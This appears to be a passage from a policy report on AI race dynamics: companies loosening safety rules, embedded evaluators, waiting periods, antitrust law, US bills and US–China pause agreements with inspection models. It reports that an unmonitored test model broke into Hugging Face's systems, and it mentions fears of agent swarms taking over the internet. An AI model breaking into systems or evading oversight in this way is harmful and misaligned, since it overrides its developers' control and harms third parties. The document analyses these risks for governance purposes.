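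A company that knows it would break a promise under pressure does better to say so. But people wanted the promise for times of pressure, and they can't plan around a company's aspirations. Anthropic may still do better than it promises. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

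### Rules that change as they start to bind

Another sign is a developer loosening a rule just before the rule would constrain it. Anthropic publishes a dated list of changes to its rules, which makes this easy to check. On May 14, 2025, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

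Anthropic argues that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal it. That is reasonable, but the timing gives outsiders reason to doubt it.

Two other changes are similarly ambiguous. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed six months instead of three between full evaluations, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve their tests. In July 2026 it began promising its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with regular clearance, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some findings. Tighter secrecy helps prevent leaks, but it also means fewer people can object.

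OpenAI's rules came under more pressure in August 2026. If a model has "Critical" capabilities, the company's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework while it was still unsure whether Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

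Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Nobody was monitoring the model, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. At least one of the rule changes that followed made OpenAI's practice stricter, though the timing looks suspicious. New monitoring, which checks everything a model writes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, is now mandatory for the most capable training runs. The failure to monitor the model was a serious lapse, but nothing in this account shows that competition caused it.

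A late change is therefore weak evidence by itself. Developers learn most about a rule when they first have to apply it, so you would expect many changes at that point even without rivals. The direction of the changes matters more. Innocent explanations become less believable if a developer loosens its rules far more often than it tightens them, and always shortly before a release.

Missed goals can be counted in the same way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* publicly archives the safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal was to build an internal method that could match all the outsiders in its reward program combined at finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic reports finishing this on October 6, almost three months early. A record like this would make it harder to drop a goal quietly, although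 Anthropic chooses the goals and judges for itself whether it has met them.

### Testing time and outside grades

Developers in a race can save time by testing less. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, compared with several months before. Some testers had less than a week with the o3 model, while one person said that testers had six months with GPT-4.

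OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. In its framework, published the same month, the company argued that more frequent releases require automated tests, with occasional deeper checks.

A shorter test isn't always a worse one, because automation can do in hours what used to take weeks, but automated tests mainly find problems that somebody already thought to test for. One tester told the *Financial Times* that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. The 2025 report is a good reason for concern about OpenAI at that time, but it doesn't establish a trend across the industry, because developers don't consistently publish how long testers had, whether they tested the final version, or how much testing remained at release.

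Outside assessors working inside the companies could fill this gap. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such assessors could notice a shrinking test schedule long before a regulator reading public documents would.

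The best-known outside grades come from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. They rose for most companies over its first three editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Z.ai | D | F | D |

These grades are some evidence that competition isn't steadily eroding everything the index measures. But the institute changed its criteria between editions, and its graders see mostly what companies publish. A company can therefore raise its grade by disclosing more, and the graders would probably miss a test it quietly shortened. The index is better for comparing companies within one edition. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities,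 which should make a board skeptical of any developer that calls itself the careful one.

The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. It criticized Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Independent experts assign the grades, which reduces the risk of bias.

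### A checklist

| Sign | Who can see it best | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Managers drop a precaution because a rival has just done so | Employees | Suggestive: one small experiment, in an exploratory analysis |
| Managers want more risk because the company is behind | Board members | Weak: significant in only one of the experiment's two full models |
| The company loosens a rule shortly before it would apply | Regulators | Documented cases, but each has another plausible explanation |
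| The company invokes a clause about rivals | Anyone, if it keeps its promise to announce this | Strong if it happens, with no known public case so far |
| Testers get less time, or don't test the final version | Employees and embedded assessors | Good reporting on OpenAI in 2025, but little systematic data |
| Fewer people see the full safety findings | Employees | Ambiguous, since secrecy also protects against leaks |
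| The company's outside grade falls | Anyone | Weak, because criteria change and graders see mostly public information |

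## Agreements between companies and laws that bind the unwilling

Assessors and board members can notice that a developer is dropping precautions, but they can't remove the pressure to drop them. Some of that pressure comes from other developers that would also rather be careful. Suppose the running example has two equally fast careful developers instead of one. Neither has to fear the reckless rival, but either could beat the other by nine months if it skipped the safety work. Each may then skip it because it expects the other to. If they could rely on each other to do the work, both would have safe systems in month 21.

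Even with such an agreement, and however much the two companies trust each other, they can work on safety only for as long as their lead over the rival lasts. A leak can cut that lead from 18 months to six, or to two if someone steals the finished model. After a leak, someone also has to slow the rival, which won't sign anything voluntarily. A law can do this if the rival is an American company, but much less easily if it is in China.

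### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

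A leader that got this help would have one fewer competitor, along with that competitor's researchers and chips. If the help cut the safety work in the running example from nine months to five, the leader would finish in month 17, just before a rival that was ready in month 18 because of a leak.

The trigger is hard to apply because only the leader knows how close it is. To prove that it has a better-than-even chance, the leader would have to show its unreleased work to a competitor that might then decide to keep competing. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the other project is value-aligned, and a company that considers itself the careful one will rarely conclude that another deserves its help. When companies are within weeks of each other, the order can change several times in two years. If they had all made the same promise, two companies that were tied might each owe the other assistance.

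The condition, read literally, may already be met. Anthropic describes itself as safety-conscious and thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. OpenAI could answer that it is just as close. It doesn't appear to have acted on the promise for any other developer, and it is unclear whether it still considers itself bound. OpenAI was a nonprofit lab when it made the promise but now has investors who expect a return. A developer or regulator shouldn't plan on OpenAI stepping aside.

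### What companies said and did in autumn 2026

By 2026 the leading companies were discussing whether everyone should slow down together. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, September 10, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted compulsory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, with evaluations that a model must pass before release.

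Two days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face breach also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

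His plan had three steps, which didn't have to happen in order. Every frontier company would let independent evaluators work inside it, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

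The heads of rival companies endorsed the plan within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Altman soon promised to let evaluators in too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

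On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign (Stan, *‘This is a start’*, 2026). The companies agreed to four layers of protection: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

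Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, and none of its four steps limits how fast a company may develop AI. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

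On November 30, Amodei outlined a proposed law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also announced Anthropic's own delays.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its two principles are that these limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, quotes both principles in a piece with the same title and calls them a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh on the second principle, but a limit that evolves could rise whenever a company gets close to it.

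OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, as its chief scientist had proposed a week earlier, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, or token. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. Anyone with access to the model can calculate its perplexity, which makes the measure suitable for a shared rule. But reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the test passages.

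On December 3 the White House published dates for the Accord. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to hold a board review by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the auditing deadline just by signing a contract.

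| What companies proposed or promised | What they had done by early December |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic had begun working with them, and OpenAI had named four organizations |
| A shared limit on the pace of progress | No agreement |
| The Accord's controls, audits and board reviews | Agreed on dates, the earliest of which is December 31 |
| A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Anthropic had promised to try 14 days by itself |
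| Capability thresholds for everyone | No agreement |

The companies had therefore made the most progress on letting outsiders watch them, but they had not agreed on anything that would make a competitor slow down.

### How embedded evaluators would work

Under Amodei's plan, evaluators get offices, access badges and company laptops. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

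Careful developers need such checks to trust each other, since secret racing can undermine pacing.

Evaluators can look for a secret project by counting chip-hours. A company that runs 100,000 chips for 30 days has 72 million chip-hours to account for. If its listed training runs, experiments and customers used 60 million, the evaluators can ask what happened to the other 12 million. The company might rent chips elsewhere under another name, so the evaluators would need to see its contracts and bills too.

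A company can more easily evade evaluators by managing them. It could pick lenient ones or hold awkward conversations without them. Evaluators who want to keep their access may also soften their reports unasked. Bank supervision, which Amodei cites as a precedent, has had this problem. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, said that her superiors pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank and then dismissed her in 2012. The New York Fed denied that she lost her job over the finding.

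Anyone relying on an evaluator's report needs to know who chose the evaluators, who can remove them, and what they may publish without the company's permission. Evaluators would be more independent if a regulator assigned them and moved them between companies than if each company invited its own.

Evaluators can only report what they find, so someone else needs the power to act on it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases, internal use and training if the risk is unacceptable, through a set procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts the procedure can avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. He still thinks the government would judge the risks better than companies assessing their own products.

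### A waiting period for everyone

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next without people understanding what is going on.

The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 1.3 times as fast. A company that waits 75 days does work that would have taken about 58 days with the new model, so it loses about 17 days. With a 14-day wait, it loses only about three.

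Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that once full self-improvement begins, six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough to reach a critical level. With the invented speedup above, a 75-day wait for each generation would delay that point by about three and a half months, and a 14-day wait by less than three weeks. Even if all research stopped during the 14-day waits, the delay would be only 84 days. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to about 85, when it needs to stop the car.

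A company that waits voluntarily risks falling behind competitors that don't. If the law makes every American developer wait, domestic rivals can't refuse, and that risk largely disappears. The wait still shortens the lead over foreign rivals. Losing three and a half months of a six-month lead leaves two and a half. A foreign rival that copies American models would also slow down somewhat, but one that can advance on its own would not.

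A developer could get around a waiting period in several ways.

| How to evade the wait | How to make that harder |
|---|---|
| Improve the model in steps too small to count as significant | Add up all gains since the last model that completed its wait |
| Call AI research ordinary software work | Keep researchers off the new model and let evaluators read the usage logs |
| Train an older, permitted model on the new model's answers | Ban training on those answers during the wait |
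| Declare the model finished early, then keep improving it | Start the clock when evaluators receive the final version |
| Use a competitor's new model instead | Apply the wait to every frontier developer that uses the model |

The line between AI research and ordinary software work is probably the hardest to police, because much of the software an AI company writes helps its researchers in some way. Lifland's group favors waiting periods but also recommends capping the computing power companies use for AI research. Evaluators could check such a cap by counting chip-hours, without judging what each model contributed. But the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap as better methods let researchers do more with the same chips.

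### Antitrust law

An agreement between AI companies to slow down may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors that agree to limit what they sell. Companies that jointly delay better models could appear to be doing that.

Good intentions are a poor defense in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures, but the court held that the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. Companies have also been accused of agreeing to delay technology for much worse reasons. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for allegedly conspiring to hold back pollution controls,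 and the carmakers settled.

Under antitrust law, any company may slow down alone, and competitors may jointly ask Congress for a law, but they take a legal risk if they agree with each other to slow down. This makes conditional promises awkward, such as Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. An analyst writing in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from working together on safety, whether or not the legal risk is real, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

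Six days after Amodei's September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). To win, the subscribers would need evidence of an actual agreement, since the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior is not enough by itself. Several executives praising the same essay on the same day is weak evidence, but records of private talks about delaying models would be much stronger. Companies that lose such cases pay triple damages, so even a lawsuit that is unlikely to succeed can discourage them from talking to each other.

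Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Each is partly right. A company can let in evaluators or publish a safety method without agreeing to compete less, but negotiating a common limit on the speed of AI development would be risky without legal protection.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With an exemption, companies could use safety meetings to divide up the market or keep out newcomers. Guidance avoids this danger but protects companies less, because a regulator can tell them it won't sue but can't stop their customers from suing. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal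 Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, helps lead the White House's AI task force. That makes a federal case over the Accord unlikely, but it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

Congress could write a narrow antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the government approve certain agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defense in antitrust suits. Congress could instead require the same waiting period of every company. Companies would then not need an agreement with each other, and the law would also cover those that would have refused to sign one.

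### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Sacks said that if the companies didn't slow down voluntarily, their proposals would be a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to its own advantage. In August he had mocked the idea of a regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licenses. He predicted long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, which wouldn't adopt the same limits (Fortune, 2026).

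The worry about newcomers is reasonable. The $25 million a year that Alexander allowed for testing is a tiny share of a leading company's budget, but a quarter of a smaller company's $100 million budget. Large companies might welcome such a rule because it would burden their smaller competitors far more than them.

According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that smaller companies that aren't at the frontier should be exempt. This deals with the cost, but it can also exempt the reckless rival. A weak developer that steals or distills a strong model may have few employees and a modest training budget, so a threshold based on company size or computing power could miss it. The duties should start when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, however its developer got there. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for rules based on capability. Under such rules, small companies would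 have to run at least a few inexpensive tests to find out whether they are covered.

A waiting period is harder to dismiss as protection for the leading companies. Amodei's version would apply to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so it would mostly slow them and give followers time to catch up. Rules requiring approval before release are more open to abuse. If applications wait in a queue, a company with good lawyers and friends in government may get through sooner than a newcomer with a safer model.

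### Three proposals in Congress

California and New York already require frontier developers to test their models and publish the results, along with a safety framework, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. These laws therefore make a reckless developer describe its precautions, but they don't stop it from racing.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals for going further, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, as Amodei wants. They differ in what they would require of a developer that rejects voluntary limits.

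| Proposal | What it would add | Would it bind a developer that refuses to slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Only if the government blocks a particular model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Yes, at release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against others, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Yes, including its pace, if the government uses that power |

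Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have to notice a dangerous model and act in time. The MONITOR Act would instead bar developers from releasing a model without approval. But approval before release comes too late if a thief has already taken the weights or the developer has already used the model to build a more powerful one.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a careful developer needs from a law. Its evaluators could detect a secret race, and the government could impose the same speed limit on every developer. Its liability rule would do less to restrain a reckless developer, because a company worth $100 billion can't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, and a developer that doesn't believe in the danger won't expect to pay anything. Amodei wants liability in addition to regulation and says following the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in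 *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and adds that liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in month 0 of the running example, they would apply from month 18, six months after the careful developers could have built their systems. That would be soon enough to stop an American rival due to finish in month 30, but too late to stop one that steals the finished model and is ready in month 14.

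## Agreements between states and ways to hold back those who refuse

An American waiting period would slow every American developer but not a rival in China. In the model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), full-speed development by one country carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rule that makes researchers work with older AI models lowers this to 68% if nobody else is racing. But if a foreign follower is racing six months behind, the same rule raises the combined risk from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader late in development, so the follower can catch up when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

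These percentages come from an illustrative scenario, not from data. Still, they give a government that wants to slow its own companies a reason to deal with the foreign rival too. It can make an agreement with the rival's government, weaken the rival, or threaten to wreck the rival's most dangerous projects.

### When both countries would rather pause

People who call a pause unrealistic usually argue that countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a two-country model to find out when that is true.

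Each country either races or pauses. Pausing here means developing AI more slowly, with full precautions, so a country that pauses can still win, and its system is safe if it does. A country that wins by racing causes a disaster 15% of the time, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. As in Armstrong's model, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the enmity if there is no disaster, but here both countries lose C if there is one.

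If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how uncertain the race is. A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

Suppose that enmity is 1 and that Δ and σ are both 0.2. The leader wins 73% of the time if both race, but only 56% if it pauses while the follower races. Its average payoffs against a racing follower are

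- racing: 0.621 − 0.15C
- pausing: 0.562 − 0.0657C.

Pausing is better when C is above 0.70. It lowers the leader's chance of winning but cuts the risk of disaster from 15% to 6.6%, because only the follower can then cause one.

The follower is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader pauses, the follower wins 27% of the time by pausing too and 44% of the time by racing. Its expected payoff is 0.269 from pausing and 0.372 − 0.0657C from racing, so it joins the pause only once C reaches 1.57. When C is between 0.70 and 1.57, the leader pauses and the follower takes advantage by racing.

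The same calculation works for any gap. Let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids disaster (0.85 here), let W be the enmity, let B = (1 − s)/σ, and let q be the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A country joins a pause when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q / (1 − s) − 1,

and pauses even against a racing rival when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q / (1 − s) − 1.

| Leader's advantage Δ | Leader pauses even if the follower races | Follower pauses if the leader does | Result at C = 1 |
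|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a leak has erased the lead) | C above 2.16 | C above 0.76 | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| 0.2 | C above 0.70 | C above 1.57 | Leader pauses, follower races, 6.6% risk |
| 0.4 | Always | C above 2.10 | Leader pauses, follower races, 3.3% risk |

A bigger lead makes it safer for the leader to pause alone, but makes the follower less willing to join, since a pause would lock in its defeat. A leak does the opposite, making the follower easier to bring into an agreement and the leader unwilling to pause without one. Lower enmity helps in every row. At an enmity of 0.7 and a gap of 0.2, the follower joins once C reaches 0.80.

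The model assumes that both countries see the same danger. A reckless rival that puts the chance of disaster near zero has no reason to pause at any of these thresholds. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing open letters, polls, and actions such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But the trend is not uniform, since President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

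### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also pay the follower to stop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, explains why this often won't work. Once the follower has stopped for long enough, it can no longer threaten to catch up, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and refuses. Paying everything at the start doesn't help either, because the follower can take the money and keep racing.

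Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader in an AI race share older technology with the follower. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an earlier one, and in return the follower does no dangerous research. The gap between them stays the same, so the follower could resume the race if the leader broke its word. The follower also avoids accidents that the leader has already learned to prevent.

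Both sides may accept this bargain only when the gap between them is the right size. In one of their examples, the follower must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to win. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it stops sharing. Their model has no such middle range when ordinary AI advances are worth little, because a follower that is far behind then gives up.

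The draft takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries get this help in exchange for not building nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build them but only nine have. They acknowledge that alliances also helped keep the number low, and that some people think civilian help has spread weapons technology. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

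Sharing AI safely would be harder still, because a general-purpose model that helps with medicine also helps with AI research. Leaks also weaken the bargain, since a follower that can already distill or steal the leader's technology has little reason to promise anything in exchange for it. Better security therefore gives the leader something to trade, as well as protecting its lead.

### Why the time to catch a cheat shrinks

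Neither country will sign an agreement if the other could cheat and win before anyone noticed. Gan's model estimates how much time a country would have to respond to cheating.

Suppose the leader stops. The follower has been advancing partly through its own research and partly by copying, but there is less to copy as the gap closes. If copying closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

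ln(1 + u) / δ

months. A follower that was keeping pace six months behind, and got about 80% of its progress from copying, would take 12 months. So a leader may be able to pause for longer than its measured lead. However, the 80% isn't a measurement. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take about a year.

In an agreed pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the more chips the follower has to use if it starts cheating.

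| Months since the pause began | Months a secret project needs to catch the paused leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

A treaty that guarantees cheating will be detected within ten months would be adequate at first but useless a year later, even though the gap between the two countries' permitted models would look the same.

Gan works out when the agreement fails by giving each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if both race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts and both race. A country gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%. At 32%, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying.

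Inspections cost money, and neither country will spend more on them than the 1.5 it gains by not racing. At the cost Gan assumes, the two can afford inspections with a 32% chance of detecting a cheat only while the cheat would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. In month 19, the time needed to catch up falls below that, and they can no longer afford those inspections.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep to the agreement |
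|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | No agreement |
| The other side needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | No agreement |

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan made up, so they are not a sound basis for planning a treaty. The useful result is that cheap inspections and fast responses can add many months.

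A theft of the leader's best AI model before the pause would be very damaging, because if both countries start level, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead isn't worth much. It lasts until month 12 if a country needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, but never starts if six months is enough. So in these two models, near-equal rivals are more willing to pause but have less time to catch each other cheating.

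A rival that sees no danger is also much harder to deter. If every risk of catastrophe is set to zero in Gan's formulas, the rival gains only 0.6 from cooperation instead of 1.5, and the chance of catching it would have to rise from 32% to 70% to deter it. Such a rival would agree to pay its share of inspections only if they cost less than a quarter of what Gan assumes.

Too much danger can also undermine an agreement to pause. If a race would end in catastrophe 80% of the time, as in Gan's simulations, the leader would rather stay paused than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat of restarting doesn't deter it. A race becomes survivable enough for the leader to restart only after six months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.

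Gan estimates that a two-year mutual pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. The 7% figure assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the second country's system, for example by defending everyone against it. If that system stays dangerous, the risk with a pause is still 79%. The pause therefore does little good unless the second country also becomes safer or the first can protect the world from it.

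### Plan A and its alternatives

The most detailed proposal for an agreement is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI advance to about the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s, then pause and work on safety until 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

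Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains the inspections in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors would watch those factories and follow every new chip to an audited data center. They would trace existing chips through sales records, and the plan's authors expect this to find 98.5% of them. They assume that China hides the rest and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can. They calculate that this would take more than a decade, and AI Futures Project puts the chance that such a project stays hidden and wins at less than 10%.

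Monitoring equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing Rodriguez's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Companies would also have to publish their AI research. Publishing would make cheating easier to spot and let weaker companies catch up, but the leader would be deliberately giving up its secrets, so a careful developer should not start publishing until the inspections work.

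To address Gan's shrinking window, Plan A would have the two sides destroy the data centers built since the deal began if it breaks down, so that neither can race with the extra chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the same interview, suggests giving each country a kill switch for the other's new data centers, or building them in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy the data centers without starting a world war.

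This could restore the original balance if the agreement broke down openly. It helps less against a secret project, which would use the extra chips until somebody noticed. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that easily destroyed data centers give an enemy a reason to strike first.

China would probably cheat if it could, but it would probably also want a deal. It is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and its leaders may also fear losing control of AI. One reader objected that China might sign only to slow the United States down. That would be a serious problem if China could hide a large part of its computing power. If it could hide only 1.5%, the deal would slow China almost as much as the United States.

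The politics look harder than the inspections. Plan A's authors put the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%. Friedman cites their estimate that the deal has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is constant, it is about 6% a year, and a deal made in 2029 has slightly less than an even chance of lasting until 2040. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan makes chips visible to both governments but doesn't specify how they would make decisions together. They could know what each other's data centers were doing and still disagree about whether it was safe to continue.

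Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress. Gan's first result is a reason for caution, because some American rules in that model raise the total risk if China never joins, even though the follower also gets most of its early progress from copying.

Plan B covers a world in which China refuses. The United States puts its AI work into one national project under the president and leads a campaign to slow China down, which starts with cyberattacks and can escalate to strikes on data centers and chip factories. By 2031 the president has to choose between trusting AI systems that nobody fully understands and going to war. The authors think Plan B is worse than Plan A even if the government carries it out well, because it buys little time and destroys the trust that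 an agreement would need.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a less violent fallback. The careful companies that are ahead would use the time their joint lead gives them to work on safety, and release their systems just before the first reckless company could overtake them.

Researchers at MIRI want a stricter agreement than Plan A. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the development of more capable AI until it can continue safely, while people keep using today's safe systems. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. It also requires inspections of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would need about five years to reach the training limit, so a small hidden cluster couldn't do much with today's methods.

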